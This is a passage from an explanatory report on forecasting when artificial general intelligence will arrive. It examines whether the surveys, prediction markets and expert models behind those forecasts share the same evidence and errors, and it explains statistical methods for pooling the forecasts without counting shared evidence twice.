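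The revisions of early 2026 look much more like a reaction to shared news. Kokotajlo and Lifland both expected the Automated Coder sooner than before, and Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* attributes another update to Claude Opus 4.5, Codex 5.2 and then Claude Opus 4.6 exceeding the writer's expectations. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster who works at METR found software forecasts made a month earlier "much too conservative". All three sources discuss METR's time horizons. Metaculus forecasters reacted less, and their median became only nine months earlier between October 2025 and March 2026.

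The best way to rule out a change of membership is to ask the same people twice. The Forecasting Research Institute did this with 264 experts and superforecasters, who rated the likely impact of AI by 2040 in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026. On a ten-level scale that compares technologies by their effect on society, the experts' average rose by 0.20 and the superforecasters' by 0.39. Because the people were the same, new members can't explain the rise. The movement was far from uniform, though. About 15% of participants went up by more than one level, but 11% went down by more than one, after nine months in which all of them could follow the same news. (The question wasn't about AGI, so it doesn't show how far anyone's arrival date moved.)

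### RAND's independent methods

Surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all shifted towards earlier dates over the past five years. In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues write that "the consistency of this shift across independent methods strengthens the signal". In a later chapter they warn that forecasters and AI companies "share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors". They don't say how much the risk of correlated errors should weaken the signal.

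Questionnaires, markets and models work differently, so a shift that appears in all three is less likely to come from a quirk of any one method, such as the wording of a survey question. But if ChatGPT caused the shift in all three, their agreement is largely a common response to one event, which is much weaker evidence than three separate discoveries pointing the same way.

The review by Sarma and colleagues rates the shift towards earlier dates as a highly robust signal, on a scale meant to reflect both consistency and independence. It cites the AI Impacts survey, Metaculus and the 80,000 Hours review for the shift, but the 80,000 Hours review is a summary that includes the other two. As further support, Sarma and colleagues mention an "independent European policy assessment reviewing the same evidence", which found that AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040 or earlier. RAND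 published both that assessment and the review by Sarma and colleagues. The assessment's writers may well have reached their own conclusions, but they added no new evidence.

Some people treat AI companies' enormous investments as an implicit forecast. The biggest investors often make the boldest predictions as well, and the review warns that the spending and the predictions reinforce each other, so neither independently confirms the other. The same caution applies to surveys and platforms whose participants read one another's forecasts.

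The language models GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 drafted most of the RAND review, while people wrote the outlines, checked the facts and revised the text. The team corrected invented citations and overstated claims, and saw no sign that the errors favoured one conclusion, but kept in mind that the models might share blind spots. The models' training data probably include many of the blogs and forum posts that human forecasters read. A summary written this way can therefore repeat what the same few texts say and seem to a forecaster like an independent opinion. This doesn't discredit the review, because readers can check its arguments.

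### The same evidence, decades apart

People who read the same things often give different AGI dates, so shared reading doesn't determine forecasts. LEAP's superforecasters expect models to manage eight-hour tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, but their median year for AGI is 2047, provided the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. The experts' dates are 2030 and 2050, so both groups leave about two decades between the two milestones.

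Kokotajlo reads the same measurements very differently. In April 2026 he thought an 80% horizon of one year would be enough for the Automated Coder. At his estimated doubling time, the horizon would grow from eight hours to one working year in less than three years. Part of the difference is definitional, because LEAP's AGI has to outperform professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, not only in coding. The rest depends on questions that can't be resolved with METR's data, such as whether success at well-defined software tasks carries over to other work. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo had thought the necessary horizon was three years. At a constant doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

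Discussion doesn't remove such differences either. The 2022 tournament lasted four months and rewarded participants for rationales that improved other people's forecasts. At the end, the superforecasters' median probability that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050 was still 20.5%, compared with 45.5% for the experts, although only about a dozen experts answered. In LEAP, a quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less.

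The best argument against treating these sources as copies of one another is that much of what each contributes is an interpretation of public evidence. Excluding every source that cites METR from the pool would discard most of these interpretations. Because the interpretations draw on the same evidence, though, the analyst should average them without extremizing.

### The missing correlation

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how strongly the errors of different AGI sources are correlated. Disagreement alone can't supply one. Suppose every forecaster's error has variance V and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The expected variance between their central forecasts is then

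$$D=V(1-\rho),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \rho=1-\frac{D}{V}.$$

D can be calculated as soon as the forecasts are published, but V is unknown until the event happens. The obvious substitute for V is the uncertainty that the forecasters report. Murphy and colleagues found that, across all their questions, this uncertainty and the disagreement between experts each made up roughly half of the total variation. If the same were true of AGI dates, D would equal the reported variance, and the correlation would depend only on how overconfident the experts are.

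| True standard deviation of the errors, relative to the reported one | Implied correlation | Most independent experts that any number could be worth |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0 | No limit |
| 1.4 times | 0.5 | 2 |
| Twice | 0.75 | 1.3 |

If the experts were perfectly calibrated, their errors would have to be unrelated, which is hard to believe of people who follow the same news. Moderate overconfidence would make the whole panel no more informative than two independent experts. The published forecasts fit every row of the table equally well.

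Past revisions don't settle whether the sources share errors. AI Impacts has run its survey only a handful of times, so there are very few changes to compare with those of other sources. Sources that revise their forecasts in step also don't necessarily make the same errors. If two forecasters both cut five years from their timelines after ChatGPT, and that was the right response, their revisions match without adding to either forecaster's error.

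Citations don't reliably show what influenced a forecast. A forecaster may cite METR in support of a view she already held, or absorb the ideas in *Situational Awareness* through colleagues and never mention it. The gaps are widest for the survey, which is the largest source, and for company leaders, who are the best informed. The survey's published curve doesn't show what its 1,714 respondents had read, and leaders who name only a year don't report their reading either.

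## Correcting a pool for shared evidence

Nobody knows how strongly the errors in different sources' AGI forecasts are correlated, but an analyst can still reduce double counting of shared evidence. Some corrections need only a rough idea of who relied on whom, while others need data that AGI surveys could collect but seldom do.

### Grouping derivative sources

The simplest correction is to group sources that rest on the same evidence, pool within each group, and then pool the groups. In the earlier example, two more organisations adopted A's 60% for AGI by the end of 2030, which raised the linear pool from 33.3% to 44%. Grouping the three identical forecasts gives a single 60%, and averaging that with B's 30% and C's 10% gives 33.3% again. The other pooling rules also return to their original results, because pooling identical forecasts produces the same forecast.

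Grouping requires no track record, only a judgement about which sources belong together. But the result depends heavily on that judgement.

| Groups | Linear pool, equal weight per group |
|---|---|
| Five separate sources | 44% |
| Three copies of A / B and C | 40% |
| Three copies of A / B / C | 33.3% |
| Three copies of A and B / C | 31.3% |
| A counted once and B / C | 27.5% |

The last two rows differ because B has a quarter of its group's weight if the copies stay in, and half if the analyst removes them first.

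It is better to group forecasts by shared evidence than by employer. The AI Futures forecasts and Thomas Kwa's belong in one group because his model is a simplified version of theirs, although he works at METR. Grouping people by background can also miss this kind of overlap. In 2022, Samotsvety worried about in-group bias, so it calculated a separate forecast for the five of its eleven forecasters who, before joining, hadn't been heavily involved in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement concerned with AI risk. They gave AGI a 26% chance within twenty years, compared with 32% for all eleven. If we ignore the trimming of extreme forecasts, the other six must have averaged about 37%, so weighting the two groups equally would still give roughly 32%. The two groups also shared much of their evidence, since most of the eleven had read the same report on AI risk, which Samotsvety discussed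 over several weekly meetings.

Grouping works badly when group members also have private evidence. The three readers of one essay who each had private evidence all reported 60%. Grouping them gives 60%, but the right answer was 85.7%. The same error could occur with insiders at three companies who all extrapolate METR's trend but have each seen a different unreleased model.

### Weights from a covariance matrix

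An analyst who knew how large each source's errors were, and how they were correlated, could calculate the best weights directly. Wang and colleagues credit the method to Bates and Granger, who worked it out for pairs of forecasts in 1969, and to Newbold and Granger, who extended it in 1974. If the forecasts are unbiased, the weights that minimise the variance of the combined error are

$$w=\frac{\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf 1}{\mathbf 1'\,\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf 1},$$

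where Σ is the covariance matrix of the errors and **1** is a column of ones. With two sources, whose errors have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ, the first source's weight is

$$w_1=\frac{\sigma_2^2-\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}.$$

Suppose a rough source's arrival dates have a standard error of ten years, a precise source's have a standard error of five, and the correlation between their errors is 0.8. The rough source gets a weight of (25 − 40)/(125 − 80), or −1/3, and the precise source gets 4/3. If the precise source gives 2040 and the rough one gives 2052, the combined date is 2036, which is earlier than both.

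This follows from the assumptions, although it looks absurd. The two sources tend to miss in the same direction, and the rough one tends to miss by more. If the rough source's date is much later than the precise one's, both are probably too late. The analyst therefore uses the rough source to help estimate the precise source's error, then subtracts that estimate.

The benefit is small, though, and depends on knowing the correlation. In the example, the negative weight reduces the standard error to about 4.5 years, from 5 years with the precise source alone. If the true correlation were 0.4, the same weights would give a standard error of 6.1 years, which is worse than ignoring the rough source. The correct weight for the rough source would then be 6%, and the combined date would be late 2040 instead of 2036.

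The covariance matrix has to come from past errors, and an AGI forecast has no known error until the question resolves. Even then, each source would have only one. With two or more sources, a matrix estimated from one error each has no inverse, so the formula can't produce weights. A pool of ten sources has 55 variances and covariances, and estimating them well would take a long record of resolved questions.

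An analyst could estimate the matrix from questions that resolve sooner, such as next year's benchmark results. This assumes that people who make similar mistakes about benchmarks will make similar mistakes about AGI. Wang and colleagues add that the best weights change when the errors are skewed or when errors in one direction do more harm than errors in the other. Both conditions probably apply to a ministry preparing for AGI. An analyst who only suspects a high correlation is better off using groups and no negative weights.

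### Predictions of other people's answers

Respondents may know more than the analyst about what evidence they share. Palley and Soll's *pivoting* method uses this knowledge by asking each respondent for their own forecast and for the average forecast they expect from everyone else.

Suppose half the people in a large survey give AGI a 20% chance by 2040 and expect the others to average 26%. The other half give it 60% and expect 46%. Everyone knows the others have seen the shared evidence but can only guess at their private evidence, so people's predictions of the others' average are closer to the shared belief than their own forecasts are.

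In the simplest version of the model, the shared evidence justifies a probability s, everyone also has private evidence of equal quality, and w is the weight that this evidence deserves in a person's forecast. In a large crowd, the private evidence averages out to the right answer θ. The average forecast f̄ and the average prediction about others ḡ are then

$$\bar f=(1-w)s+w\theta,\qquad \bar g=(1-w)s+w\bar f.$$

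Subtracting the second equation from the first and rearranging gives

$$\theta=\bar f+\frac{\bar f-\bar g}{w}.$$

In the example, f̄ is 40% and ḡ is 36%. People whose own forecasts are 40 points apart make predictions about others that are 20 points apart, so w is 0.5. The right answer is therefore 40% + 4%/0.5, or 48%. The shared belief s is 32%, which means that a person who forecast 32% would expect everyone else to agree.

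Real answers are too noisy to estimate w reliably, and some respondents have no private evidence at all. *Minimal pivoting*, Palley and Soll's simple version, therefore adds the difference between f̄ and ḡ once, which gives 44% here. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, proposes adding it twice, which gives 48%. If a share p of the crowd has private evidence, adding the difference ψ times multiplies the error of the plain average by

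$$1-\psi\,p\,w.$$

Since p and w lie between 0 and 1, this multiplier stays between −1 and 1 as long as ψ is no more than 2. Within the model, an analyst can therefore at most double the correction without risking a larger error than the plain average's.

Rilling compared the methods on data from twelve earlier experiments. The table shows root mean squared errors for seven of them, and the figures are comparable only within a row.

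| Task | Average | Minimal pivot | Neutral pivot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calories in pictured food | 419 | 399 | 382 |
| Prices of pictured groceries | 8.90 | 8.32 | 7.79 |
| Biased coins, everyone has separate private tosses | 7.53 | 5.34 | 5.29 |
| Biased coins, only some people have separate private tosses | 12.77 | 10.74 | 9.36 |
| Biased coins, all informed people see the same extra tosses | 9.30 | 8.53 | 8.54 |
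| College basketball, round of 64 | 0.434 | 0.431 | 0.431 |
| College basketball, round of 16 | 0.436 | 0.429 | 0.423 |

The neutral pivot beat the plain average in all twelve experiments and had the lowest error of any method in eight. A larger correction would have worked best in nine of the twelve. But the improvement was smallest for the round of 64 in basketball, and the basketball games were the only real future events in the collection. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes the gains in Palley and Soll's own four studies as slight but significant.

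In the coin experiments, minimal pivoting reduced the error by 16% to 29% when informed people had separate tosses, but by only 8% when they had all seen the same extra tosses. Employees of one AI company who have all tested the same unreleased model resemble the second case. *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared* (Palley, 2016) develops a different pivot for each of three ways the information may be distributed, but an analyst would have to know which one applies. Palley and Soll also found that minimal pivoting helped less when the true probability was close to 0% or 100%, as it may be for AGI within two years.

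Two later variants use the same two questions. *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem* uses them to weight each person individually. The *surprising overshoot* method had the lowest error in the other four of Rilling's comparisons. It calculates the share of people who expect others to forecast more than the actual average. In the model, this equals the share of people whose own forecasts are too high. If the share is 20%, the method takes the forecast that 20% of respondents exceed.

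In *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Metabeliefs*, Peker and Wilkening (2024) use the answers to estimate the shared belief, then extremize the average away from it. This gives extremizing a reference point, which it usually lacks. In the example, extremizing the 40% average away from 50% by a factor of 1.73 would lower it to 33%, but extremizing it away from the shared 32% by the same factor raises it to 46%, because the private evidence favours earlier arrival. In tests on general knowledge, sports and art prices, their method was generally better calibrated than the alternatives.

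An AGI survey could collect the data with one extra question. Respondents would give their probability of high-level machine intelligence by 2040, then estimate the average probability the other respondents will give. The survey should use fixed years, because a few very late dates can dominate an average of dates. It also needs a fairly large group, since Rilling finds that the neutral pivot performs poorly with about five people. Pivoting therefore can't correct a pool of three published sources, but it could correct the survey within that pool.

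Similar data already exist. Hadshar describes how the organisers of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked participants for their own long-range forecasts and for predictions of what other experts and superforecasters would say. The organisers used the predictions about others to score participants, not to pivot the results.

The biggest obstacle to using pivoting on AGI forecasts is probably that respondents have seen one another's forecasts. If everyone has read the last survey and predicts the new average correctly, ḡ equals f̄ and pivoting makes no correction, however much evidence they share. Like other corrections for shared information, pivoting also amplifies any mistakes people make in interpreting their private evidence.

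### Forecasts made before deference

An organiser can prevent some double counting by collecting each forecaster's own estimate before forecasters adjust to one another. If C had recorded its 10% before moving halfway towards A's 60%, an analyst could pool the 10% instead of the 35% that C published. The organiser would ask for a probability and the main evidence behind it, then reveal the other answers and ask again. Keeping both answers lets an analyst see who moved and towards whom.

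An organiser has to collect independent forecasts early, because a forecaster who has followed Metaculus for years can't easily say what she would believe if she hadn't. This is easier with new evidence, since the organiser can ask for forecasts on the day a benchmark result comes out, before commentary on it has spread.

Postponing discussion may do less harm than one might expect. Hastie, Burrows and Xia (2016), in *Information-Pooling in Wisdom of Crowds Judgments*, report that most tests haven't found dramatic gains in accuracy when groups share information before judging, although idealised examples suggest that it should sometimes help. Karger (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, found "minimal convergence of beliefs" during the 2022 tournament. For groups like that, pooling the first forecasts might give a similar result to pooling the last.

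Still, keeping forecasters independent can make their forecasts worse. *Collective Wisdom* (2011), an online post, quotes the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who argues that if crowds were wise only because their errors are uncorrelated, science would progress much faster if scientists didn't read each other's papers. He finds that hard to take seriously. An AGI forecast from someone who has read no AI research is independent but probably worth little. Discussion can also expose a calculation error that everyone has made. It is therefore better to let forecasters read all the evidence they want and withhold only other people's probabilities, though the separation will never be complete because many essays contain both.

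Rewarding independent forecasts is also hard when the event may be decades away. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose paying forecasters for predicting the median forecast of a separate panel. In a randomised experiment on questions that resolved, people paid this way were as accurate as people paid for predicting the outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group without such incentives. The 2022 tournament used this method for its questions about years after 2030.

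Reciprocal scoring gives forecasters a reason to leave out what only they know. *Reciprocal Scoring* gives the example of a forecaster who has read an untranslated article that the other panel has probably missed, and suggests using large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. If each has a 1% chance, it is about 60%. An insider's confidential knowledge is closer to the second case, and a colleague on the other team who had it might not be allowed to share it.

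Giving more weight to people who are good at predicting other participants' forecasts would also be risky. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters scored higher than experts on this because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. Hadshar notes that this may be because they were a small social group who had spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. Weighting by these scores could therefore favour the people who share the most evidence.

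### One model of the evidence

Instead of correcting the forecasts, an analyst can go back to the evidence behind them. She lists each piece once, however many sources cite it, and starts from a prior. If e₁, …, e_m are the pieces of evidence, the odds of AGI by a given date become

$$o=o_0\prod_{k=1}^{m}\frac{P(e_k\mid \text{AGI},\,e_1,\dots,e_{k-1})}{P(e_k\mid \text{no AGI},\,e_1,\dots,e_{k-1})}.$$

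Each likelihood ratio depends on the evidence already included, as with the overlapping disease tests. Neyman adds that tests can also complement each other, for example by detecting different subtypes of the disease.

In an invented example, an analyst starts with a 10% chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2030. She judges METR's time horizon trend to be three times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't. A company survey that reports much faster coding would have a likelihood ratio of 2 by itself, but only 1.2 once the trend is known, because both reflect the same progress in software. Her updated odds are (1/9) × 3 × 1.2, which is a probability of 28.6%. Using 2 instead of 1.2 would count some of that progress twice and give 40%.

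No one can look up these ratios, so the answer depends heavily on who builds the model. Another analyst might accept the same list but give METR's trend a ratio of 1.5, because she doubts that success at software tasks carries over to other work. Her result would be 16.7%, below the ministry's 20% threshold for buying its safeguard. Using a single model avoids counting evidence twice but discards the other forecasters' interpretations of it.

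If several analysts work separately from the same list, the ministry recovers some of those interpretations and can average the analysts' results without extremizing. For results of 28.6% and 16.7%, the linear pool is 22.6% and the geometric mean of odds is 22.0%. If the list leaves out something important, all the analysts will miss it. If insiders refuse to disclose their evidence, the analysts can treat an insider's forecast as one item on the list and estimate how much it adds to the public evidence.

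### A procedure for a small pool

An analyst with only a few published sources usually has to rely on grouping them and on what the forecasters reveal about their methods. The procedure below applies to A, B and C, now assuming that B is partly derived from A.

1. Match the events. Assume that all three sources forecast the same event without conditions and that their forecasts are equally recent.
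2. Map the overlaps. Assume that B's publisher explains that it gave A's forecast a weight of 25% and its own earlier forecast a weight of 75%, and that C used neither. B's own probability x for the years up to 2030 then satisfies 0.75x + 0.25 × 60% = 30%, so x is 20%. The same calculation gives 45% for 2031–2040, 23.3% for 2041–2060 and 11.7% for later or never.
3. Choose the groups, in more than one way if the evidence allows it. If B's own forecast rests on separate evidence, it can replace B's published forecast as a third source. If it rests on the same evidence as A's, the published forecasts of A and B should form one group, with C as the other.
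4. Compute several rules. Assume equal weights for groups and for sources within a group. Don't extremize, because nothing here identifies separate private evidence.
5. Report the range of results along with the assumptions behind it.

| AGI by end 2030 | No correction | A's influence removed from B | A and B in one group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 33.3% | 30.0% | 27.5% |
| Logarithmic pool over the four periods | 30.6% | 26.9% | 24.2% |
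| Geometric mean of odds | 29.3% | 25.7% | 23.0% |
| Quantile averaging | 20% | 18% | 16% |

Both corrections lower the forecast under every rule because they reduce the influence of A, the source that forecasts AGI soonest. The ministry still buys the safeguard in the first three rows. With quantile averaging it doesn't, but it wouldn't have before the correction either.

Quantile averaging suits curves of the same shape, and A's curve is much narrower than C's, so the analyst has a reason to leave that method out of the main range. She should decide this before seeing the results and still publish the excluded figures. Her corrected range for the end of 2030 is 23% to 30%, compared with 29% to 33% without a correction. For the end of 2040, the same three rules give 56% to 64%, compared with 63% to 66% uncorrected.

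The 25% weight that B gave to A is the assumption most worth checking. If the weight was 40%, B's own forecast for 2030 was 10%. Using that in place of the published figure lowers the linear pool to 26.7% and the geometric mean of odds to 20.9%. If the weight was above about 42%, the geometric mean falls below the ministry's threshold. At a weight of 50%, B's own forecast would have been zero, and so would the geometric mean. The ministry should ask B's publisher what weight it gave to A before computing any more pools.
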